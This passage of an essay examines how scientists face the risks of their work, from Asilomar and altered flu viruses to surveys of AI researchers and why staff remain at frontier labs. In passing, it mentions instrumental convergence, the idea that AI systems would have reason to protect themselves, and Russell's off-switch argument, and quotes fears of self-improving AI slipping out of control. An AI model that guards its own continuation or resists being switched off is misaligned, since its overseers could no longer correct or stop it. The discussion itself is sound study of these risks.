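Several circumstances made this easier than it would be for most technologies. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public funds, so the US National Institutes of Health could make its grants conditional on following the rules. The general pause lasted about seven months, and the scientists expected to resume most of their experiments. Little money was at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, but Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first big company to use it, until 1976. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this approach.

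The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), the social scientists Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticised the organisers for treating the problem as one of laboratory safety that scientists could solve themselves, and for leaving out wider questions that the public might have wanted to decide. Facing one risk openly may make it easier to ignore others. But 150 people could hardly have settled the ethics of human genetics in four days, and if they had tried, they might not have agreed on safety either. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had imposed and lifted the pause on their own.

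The accidents the biologists feared never happened, and within a few years the National Institutes of Health had relaxed most of the rules. Watson came to regard the episode as a mistake. The biologists probably did overestimate the danger, but they couldn't have known this in 1974, and they gave up little to find out.

About 300 people met at Asilomar again in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with AI, and invited more people from outside science. The participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Two months earlier, 38 scientists had warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and argued that nobody should create them. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life and were giving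 up their own goal, though they thought it was at least a decade away.

### Two views of altered viruses

Researchers who alter dangerous viruses have also paused their work, but they have never reached a similar agreement. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. They wanted to learn how such viruses might begin to spread between people. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone might misuse the published results.

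In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. The papers were published during the pause. An American advisory board had first asked the journals to leave out details, but then withdrew most of its objections. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding some work of this kind on flu and two other groups of viruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017, once it had a new procedure for reviewing proposals.

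The two sides' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of at least 100,000. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory has a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. They multiplied the recorded rate of infections in American high-security laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, by their estimate of the chance that such an infection would spread widely, 5% to 60%. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory took much stronger precautions than the average one, and estimated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in billions of years.

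Nathan and Hyams interviewed researchers in biotechnology and AI for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022). They summarise the virologists' view that critics exaggerated the likelihood of lab escapes and ignored recent improvements in safety. In 2023 more than 150 virologists published a commentary calling for a more rational discussion of their field. They see the critics as outsiders who don't know how the laboratories work. The critics answer that virologists' grants and reputations depend on the research whose risk they are estimating.

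Both complaints could be right. Fouchier knew his laboratory's precautions better than anyone, but people also tend to overrate their control over events. Lipsitch had less to lose from a ban, though the other kinds of flu research he had argued for might have gained from one. We can't tell from their interests which number is closer to the truth. We would learn more from how often laboratories with Fouchier's precautions have accidents, but there are few such laboratories and no general requirement to publish their mistakes.

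Covid-19 gave both sides more to lose. Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. If it came from a laboratory, virologists as a profession would share the blame for millions of deaths, so they have a strong reason to hope that it didn't. Critics who have publicly argued for a laboratory origin also have reputations to protect.

American policy has since become stricter and less settled. In May 2025, the day before new rules from the previous administration were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and other countries with poor oversight. He also suspended it in the United States until the White House completed a replacement policy. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the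 replacement. Unlike the 2012 pause, this one was imposed by politicians, and researchers had no say in when it would end.

### What made the difference

| Case | What stopping would have cost | Who assessed the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol from 1925 | The sellers' main product | Briefly a public committee, then mostly scientists paid by the industry |
| CFCs before 1974 | Unknown, because nobody proposed it | Nobody; the risk was unknown |
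| CFCs after 1974 | About 2% of DuPont's revenue by 1988 | Mostly independent scientists |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Some months of research | The researchers themselves |
| Altered viruses since 2011 | Grants, and for some researchers their main line of work | Researchers, their critics and government panels |

People faced the risk most readily when stopping required little sacrifice and they expected to start again. Personal safety seems to have mattered less. Midgley kept promoting his product after it had made him ill, while DuPont's managers confronted the risk of theirs even though a thinner ozone layer put them in no special danger.

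It also mattered whether people outside the industry could find out what was happening. Rowland and Molina did not need DuPont's permission to study the atmosphere, and researchers could later use satellites and ground stations to check their conclusions. With leaded petrol, forty years passed before anyone outside the industry made comparable measurements. Independent scrutiny isn't always necessary, since the biologists at Asilomar judged their own work and still chose caution, but they had much less to lose than Kehoe's employers did.

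These are a few famous cases, and the favourable conditions tended to occur together, so we can't tell how much each condition mattered. AI has some of the conditions of 1974, since only a few companies can train the most capable models. But those companies compete for enormous revenues, and a researcher like Lena couldn't assume that a pause would end within seven months.

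## What do surveys and interviews of AI researchers show?

Few people in AI have Bengio's reputation or have had to defend a product as Kehoe did, so we can't infer from their cases what most researchers think. To learn about the rest of the profession, social scientists have interviewed AI researchers, sent them questionnaires and read their papers.

### Fifteen long interviews

Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen people, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields. The interviews lasted thirty to eighty minutes and covered catastrophic risks and how to govern them. Nathan and Hyams sorted the responses into four themes.

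They called the first the "engineering mindset", a strong wish to understand something or make it work that leaves little curiosity about policy questions. One AI researcher felt "a lot happier and at ease" when just understanding and building things. Another, a senior man, said he would rather live in a world where he didn't have to think about such questions, because he found them "boring and distressing".

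His remark comes close to describing avoidance, and unlike Bengio, he was describing his feelings at the time. But he was talking about policy, which can be distressing for reasons unrelated to extinction. He also used the word "boring", and people neglect dull subjects without being afraid of them. He had given the subject some thought, too. When the interviewer pressed him on what might make AI safer, he hesitated and then suggested regulating the big technology companies. He thought only a small minority of his colleagues took seriously the arguments about misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend.

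Nathan and Hyams use the term "self-government" for scientists regulating themselves. One AI expert worried that this put "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop", while another said it was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening in AI. Interviewees tended to doubt that scientists today would reach anything like the Asilomar agreement of 1975.

The third theme, "pure incentives", covers money and careers. One researcher described technical experts who moved to Washington to work on policy, then returned to California for the salaries. Nathan and Hyams suspect that explaining everything by incentives also lets scientists place responsibility outside their own community. The last theme, "norms and persuasion", includes academic fashions and moral arguments. A few interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good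 as they can, kept researchers interested in these risks.

Many of the interviewees saw themselves as exceptions among unconcerned colleagues. One thought the "joy and pleasure of discovery" was so powerful that scientists would find some reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous. Another said that computer scientists know somebody will have to build institutions to control what they are making, but think "it's somebody else's job". But the interviewees had detailed opinions about policy, from screening DNA orders to keeping audit trails of large data transfers. They often said the most about a field close to their own, where they had less influence.

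Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations. Scientists may care more about these risks than they admit to one another, so each wrongly feels alone. Or most scientists may be unconcerned, and the few who agree to a long interview about global catastrophes are exceptions. If the first explanation is true, some AI researchers' silence has little to do with avoidance, because they already worry about the risks but don't say so.

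The interviews can't settle this. Nathan and Hyams found people through their own contacts and recommendations, and chose them for variety, so even if five of the fifteen had found the subject distressing, we couldn't conclude that a third of AI researchers do. Twelve of the fifteen worked in the United States and the other three in the European Union. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, since Nathan and Hyams submitted their paper in January 2021, almost two years before its release.

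### How likely do researchers think disaster is?

Etzioni didn't ask about harm in his one-question survey of AAAI fellows in 2016, but AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, has asked about it in four larger surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the results of the fourth, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

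AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous survey. The median answer was 10%, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

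Researchers have become more worried as their forecasts have shortened:

| Survey | Year by which they gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The figures in the last column aren't fully comparable, because those for 2016 and 2022 refer to a long-run effect that is "extremely bad", the wording in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Still, the pattern resembles that of Bengio and Hinton, who became more alarmed when they decided that human-level AI was closer than they had thought.

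Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when automation would have a 50% chance of happening, the forecast was 2042 for every task but 2098 for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), which reports on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Researchers whose forecasts can move by half a century may not have firm views about the danger either, and some may say "10%" just to mean that such an outcome is possible.

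Nine out of ten people invited didn't reply. If a fifth of them would have given a figure of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, not 51%, and if three fifths would have, it would be about 59%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a higher response rate, about 15%, but much the same problem. Low response rates are a particular problem for a study of avoidance, because people who would rather not think about the danger can delete the invitation, as can people who think the danger is silly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

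The AI Impacts survey probably reached too few people at frontier labs, because those labs now publish less in the venues it used to find participants. If Lena's employer no longer lets her publish, she won't be invited. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the first twelve interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says it is at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade recruited through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews show that some people inside the labs are facing the risk but can't be used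 to estimate how many.

Researchers can recognise the danger without wanting to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 34% would have felt most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. Opinion may have shifted since. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews, a news outlet, nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. But the sample was small, the question was different, and the poll took place only weeks after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

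### Are researchers less worried than the public?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to how AI Impacts frames its questions, arguing that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as able to predict the future and leaves little room for other concerns. Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, had already complained in the organization's *FAQ* that misunderstandings lead people to underestimate her methods.

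O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted papers in AI and related fields. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They compared the results with surveys of the British public from 2023.

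Two other surveys asked people in the field and the public similar questions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and a sample of American adults for a 2025 report. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the public with people who work with AI and language technology.

| Opinion | Researchers or practitioners | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
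| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew |
| AI's long-term impact will be favourable | 33% | 10% | *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* |

AI researchers are clearly more optimistic than the public, mostly because they expect greater benefits. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked which harms AI might cause, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced contact between people.

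O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025). About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This counts against one idea the affect heuristic might suggest, that researchers like AI too much to notice its dangers.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The existential risk category is rather narrow, since others covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). But even if no answer was counted twice, these five categories add up to only 12%.

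Half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction, but few call it their greatest worry. These two results don't strictly conflict, because they came from different samples and different questions. But there was a similar gap within the 2024 AI Impacts survey, where 83% of researchers thought AI's spreading of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and only 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

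Respondents may expect the worst outcomes to come from something else, such as engineered viruses, or to be more than thirty years away. They may have written down a probability without much thought. Or they may believe the number without feeling anything about it, much as Bengio says he understood Russell's argument before he had absorbed what it meant. Only the last explanation resembles avoidance, and even that could be due to scope insensitivity, one of the biases on Critch's list.

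Nearly a quarter of the answers O'Donovan and colleagues received concerned how people use AI, including malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. This worry is convenient for researchers, because if the trouble starts with users, researchers don't have to change their own work. But two thirds of the researchers also agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do, which suggests that the profession isn't in denial about its part in the problem.

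Researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The surveys of toxicologists showed a similar pattern, and in both cases people may have chosen employers who suit their opinions. But company researchers were more likely than academics to name jobs (9% compared with 7%) or hype (7% compared with 4%) as their main worry.

Views also differ by speciality. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI governance researchers rated four risk scenarios as more imminent than technical researchers did. The technical researchers may have known more about what the systems couldn't yet do, or the governance researchers may have chosen their field because they were worried.

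*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts, including governance and technical specialists, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction. Like the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed, one panel member spoke about others rather than themselves, complaining of the "technology-loving researcher" who builds AI "with only technology in mind" in a comment quoted by IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

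### Do unconcerned researchers know the arguments?

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, covered their knowledge of AI safety as well as their opinions. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to do certain things, such as protect themselves. Russell's argument about the off switch depends on this idea. The experts least concerned about AI safety also tended to know the fewest of its concepts.

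Krueger had said that colleagues who dismissed the danger often didn't know the arguments, and Field's results support him. But we can't tell from a small survey of this kind what causes the correlation, and there are at least three possible explanations.

1. Ignorance: researchers who haven't met the arguments have no reason to be concerned.
2. Selection: researchers who are already concerned read about safety and learn its vocabulary, while the others spend their time on something else.
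3. Avoidance: researchers who suspect they would find the arguments upsetting stay away from them.

Who chooses to take part can strongly affect a group's average estimate of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that people who came to a public event at Harvard University about AI and existential risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. That is about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The attendees answered before the event began, so the gap probably reflects who chose to come.

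An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers who have never heard of instrumental convergence would read either a clear two-page account of it or two pages on something unrelated. If ignorance was the reason for their calm, those who read the account should become more concerned. If they were calm because they had better reasons or weren't interested in the subject, reading it may change little. Avoidance would be more likely if some of them didn't want to read the account at all, especially those whose own work the argument threatened. An engineer who doesn't know the term may still have worked out the idea for herself.

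### What researchers write in their papers

Unlike a survey, an analysis of researchers' papers doesn't depend on who responds. The study by Birhane and colleagues mentioned earlier found that only 1% of highly cited machine-learning papers discussed a possible harm. That study is now dated, because it covered papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences the papers came from, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including any negative consequences.

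*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a random sample of 300 of these statements. In them, researchers wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and some suggested ways to limit the harm. They could discuss these consequences when a conference asked them to, so their earlier silence was at least partly due to custom.

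The statements are also poor evidence that researchers had thought hard about harm. Authors who considered the requirement irrelevant to their work could say so, and the quality of a statement didn't affect a paper's overall rating. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected all the statements from 2020 for *AI Ethics Statements* and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. NeurIPS had already replaced the requirement with a checklist after one year.

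A 2026 paper uses the word "sidepromising" for justifying harmful work by its hypothetical benefits. For example, engineers who build a system for recognising faces in a crowd might write that it could help find lost children, though none of them is working on that. The benefit may be real, and scientists often can't predict who will use their results. But the argument becomes suspicious when they mention remote benefits freely and dismiss equally remote harms as speculation. Lena could check for this double standard by considering the opposite, and a reader could look for it in published papers by comparing how much evidence the researchers require for benefits and for harms.

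Even a clear double standard in published papers would leave the motive uncertain. Researchers write for reviewers and funders, who like to hear about benefits, so a one-sided paper may be an attempt to win them over by someone who privately worries a great deal.

### How to test for avoidance

None of these studies measured avoidance directly. That would require offering AI researchers unwelcome information and seeing who turns it down, as in the experiment where some people paid not to learn whether they had herpes.

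Suppose a team tests the safety of methods from two areas of AI, language models and robotics, and keeps the results secret. It then invites 400 researchers, half from each area, to a study of how scientists read test results. The invitation doesn't mention danger, so people who dislike the subject have no special reason to refuse. At the end of the session, each participant can spend two minutes reading either a summary of one result or something on another topic. A computer randomly chooses whether the summary covers the participant's own area or the other one.

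Reading the summary would take no extra time and the results are new, so nobody could decline because she was busy or already knew them. The experimenters would promise not to record what any named person read, which would reassure employees who might otherwise have to report a bad result. Most scientists are more curious about their own area, so curiosity couldn't explain it if 20% refused to read about their own area and only 8% refused to read about the other. With 200 people in each group, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

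The experimenters could also tell participants beforehand whether the result was reassuring or worrying. This would help distinguish boredom from distress, since what the senior researcher told Nathan and Hyams could reflect either. Someone who finds the subject boring should skip both kinds of result, but someone who finds it distressing should mainly skip the worrying ones.

This would detect researchers who avoid the evidence, but not those who read it and then accept a weak objection to it. To detect the second group, the experimenters could describe the same safety test to everyone, tell half that the system had passed and half that it had failed, and ask how much they trusted the test. A surprising result can deserve more doubt, so the experimenters would also have to ask everyone beforehand what result they expected, and compare people who had the same expectations but different amounts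 to lose.

Assigning the stakes at random would be better still. Some research funders choose among equally good proposals by lottery. A week after the draw, the winners have a stake in their projects that the losers lack, but they haven't yet learned anything new about the risks. If the winners already rated their own line of research as less dangerous than the losers rated theirs, the difference would be hard to explain by knowledge or by the kind of person who applies. Winning might also put people in a better mood, which could make any danger seem smaller, so the experimenters should also ask both groups about an unrelated one, such as nuclear power.

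A grant is a small stake compared with shares in a frontier lab, and labs don't give out shares at random. But they hire people in groups and assign them to teams. A lab with several equally suitable recruits could draw lots to decide who improved its models and who tested them for dangerous abilities, and ask all of them to estimate the risks of AI before and after the draw. The lab would have to let outsiders run the survey and promise never to see individual answers. Otherwise, the recruits might write what they thought their new employer wanted to hear.

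## Why do researchers who accept the danger keep working?

Some AI researchers say publicly that their work could kill everyone, yet they keep doing it. They accept the arguments for the danger, so denial can't be the whole explanation. In September 2026, one such researcher resigned and tried to explain why his colleagues stayed.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces most of his resignation posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He had heard senior people who sounded measured in the press express fear in private.

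Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalised" what was at stake, which resembles Bengio's description of himself after reading Russell's book. He thought people at Anthropic did understand the stakes, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

*Scoop*, an interview for Axios (Mills, 2026), reports that he left Anthropic after four months, which cost him money because employees' shares start to vest after six. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still stood to gain if one of the companies he was criticising did well. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he objected to the race itself because a company under that pressure would have to "cut corners". He thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify going faster.

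In the Time interview *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among the people who stayed. Bengio later quoted the passage in his open letter. Coxon said these people had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could, even if they saw "a decent chance" that everything would spiral out of control.

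Coxon had only four months to learn what motivated his colleagues, but Evan Hubinger, who stayed and leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely agreed with him. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger himself put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, though he considered the risk from present models low.

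*If Anyone Builds It* questions whether everyone who quotes such odds really believes them. It points to the lack of grief or horror in the way some people talk about extinction, and suggests that these people accept the argument without expecting anything to happen to them. That would be a subtler kind of avoidance. Coxon's report of private fear is evidence against this explanation for at least some of his colleagues, and calm isn't good evidence of disbelief anyway, since surgeons also stay calm about dangers they believe are real.

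### Five reasons to stay

Elon Musk gave the simplest reason in June 2025, in remarks quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. He had been slow to work on AI because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but then he decided that AI was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Hinton used to console himself with a similar thought, which he called "the normal excuse". If AI would arrive at the same time and in the same form anyway, a researcher who refuses to build it gives up a career without making anyone safer.

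Another reason to keep working is that somebody careful should be in the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a strong version of this argument in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he thinks a careful lab with a six-month lead could stop just short of superintelligence and spend those months on safety research, with help from its most advanced models. It would release the result just before a less careful rival caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a pause. On his argument, researchers who help a careful lab stay ahead give it more time for safety research.

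The lead helps only if the lab uses it that way, and building it may make rivals hurry. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the blogger Alberto Romero writes that xAI was meant to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. A careful company may also want rules that suit it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin criticises a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating. By his account, the government could have halted a model's training only by proving to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and the order would have expired after 45 days.

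Safety researchers also say they need access to the best models, because a fault that appears only in the most capable systems can't be studied in weaker ones. Employees can also object to a bad decision before outsiders hear about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would start helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, in November 2025. He didn't think any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he favoured coordinated limits on AI. He promised to leave if he came to think his work there was doing too little good, a promise that Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had not made.

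This reason doesn't cover Lena, who makes models more capable, and not everyone who studies safety has to work for a lab. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. Rai (2026) writes in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wants companies to report near-misses and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. Outside evaluators still depend on the companies for access, so Benton's new job will be easier if some people who agree with him keep working at those companies.

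The fourth reason is that AI could do enormous good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and pointed out that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that things go fine. If Anyone Builds It compares this risk with that of bridges, which engineers design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure in fifty years; Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit.

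Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. But if the delay also reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, on average. The benefits are therefore a good reason to hurry only if waiting would hardly reduce the risk. Some people believe this. One OpenAI employee considers superintelligence a serious threat but thinks it very unlikely to kill everyone in the next few decades, so he is happy to build things that help people now.

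Finally, a researcher may think that leaving changes nothing, because a company with thousands of employees won't stop when one of them goes. Coxon's departure suggests that leaving can have some effect. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Benton says it prompted him to explain his own departure. But resignations may lose their effect as they become common. When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn, he admitted that such announcements had become "something of a cliché" (quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

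### Lena's replacement

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that works on them, and tells him that a more zealous chemist will take it if he refuses. Someone who cares only about results should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked that George would have to act against the commitments that make him who he is. The replaceability argument holds that one's own work makes little difference because someone else would have done it. Even if that is true, it may not settle whether one should do the work.

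The facts are also harder to establish than they look. Suppose Lena's work adds 100 units of risk a year, and her replacement would be slightly less good at the job and add 90. Her leaving seems to remove only 10 units. But the replacement would otherwise have been doing something else:

| What the replacement would otherwise do | Total risk if Lena stays | Total risk if she leaves | Effect of leaving |
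|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside AI | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Add 80 units at a rival lab, which hires an outsider who adds 70 | 180 | 160 | −20 |
| Add 80 units at a rival lab, which can't fill the job | 180 | 90 | −90 |
| Remove 50 units by doing safety research | 50 | 90 | +40 |

If the labs can keep drawing new people into the field, Lena is nearly right that her leaving makes no difference. If they can't, a job somewhere goes unfilled, and her leaving removes most of the risk that her work adds. Her leaving does harm if someone leaves useful safety research to take her old job.

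Two other things could change the answer. Perhaps Lena insists on tests that her replacement would skip, and this removes 30 units. In the first row, the total would then be 70 if she stayed and 90 if she left, so she should stay. Or perhaps she would leave to do safety research and remove 50 units. Then leaving would be slightly better even in the last row, with a total of 40 instead of 50. But she can't assume she would be irreplaceable in the good job if she is replaceable in the harmful one. If a safety organisation had another candidate almost as good as Lena, she would add little by joining it.

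Labs' behaviour suggests that the best researchers are hard to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* puts their worth at tens of millions of dollars each. In a close race, a company might pay a fortune for someone only slightly better than the next candidate, so this isn't proof. Still, it would be odd for Lena to tell her friends that anybody could do her job if she tells her employer she is irreplaceable.

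### When many people give the same reason

Suppose that 1,000 researchers each add 100 units of risk, and that only 200 people outside the labs could replace them, adding 90 units each. Any one researcher can correctly say that her leaving would remove just 10 units, because someone would replace her. But if all 1,000 left, they would remove 82,000 of the 100,000 units, because 800 of the jobs would stay empty. Adding up their individual estimates gives only 10,000.

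The philosopher Jonathan Glover made a similar point in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later, troubled by what they have done, they come back and each take one bean from every bowl. All the villagers still go hungry. Each bandit can truthfully say that he made no noticeable difference to any villager, but that doesn't excuse what the bandits did together.

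This doesn't tell Lena what to do if the other 999 stay. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable openly faced this problem in 2025. He thought his work was probably good overall because he wanted Anthropic specifically to have more influence, though he saw it as a drawback that the work sped up AI. He said he would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt as he did, but he didn't believe they were reasoning the same way.

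Romero calls the race a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it is certain that its rivals have stopped. Many people at the labs say they would rather everyone stopped. If they mean it, their problem is easier, because they only need to be confident that the others will stop too. We can also check their explanation, since a lab that races only because of its rivals should want reliable ways to verify that everyone has slowed down, and should slow down once it has them.

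### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that when people with ordinary moral standards do serious harm, they usually keep their standards but find ways to exempt some of their own conduct, and so avoid guilt. He called this moral disengagement. In a 1975 experiment with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, he had students choose the strength of the electric shocks that other people would supposedly receive for making mistakes. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others than when each was personally responsible.

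Bandura eventually described eight mechanisms. Six of them have recognisable counterparts among the reasons for staying at a lab:

| Mechanism | What people do | Possible version at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Present harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose | "AI will cure diseases" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Use mild or playful words for it | Swapping "p(doom)" figures over coffee |
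| Advantageous comparison | Set it beside something worse | "Our rivals would be more reckless" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Hold someone in authority responsible | "Governments should regulate us" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it | "Someone else would do it anyway" |
| Disregarding consequences | Ignore or minimise the harm | "Today's models are safe, so I needn't think about the next ones" |

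The other two mechanisms, dehumanising the victims and blaming them, fit less well because the victims of an AI catastrophe would include the researchers and their families.

In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo reported a survey of staff at three American prisons that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams used such justifications the most, while staff who comforted the prisoners and their families tended to reject them. The staff may have adopted their views to make their work bearable, but they may also, like the toxicologists, have chosen jobs that suited views they already held.

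A reason can appear in Bandura's table and still be true. A surgeon who says she cuts people open for a worthy purpose is offering a moral justification, and she is right. AI researchers who say their rivals are more reckless may also be right. The table is most useful for showing researchers which of their beliefs they have an incentive not to check.

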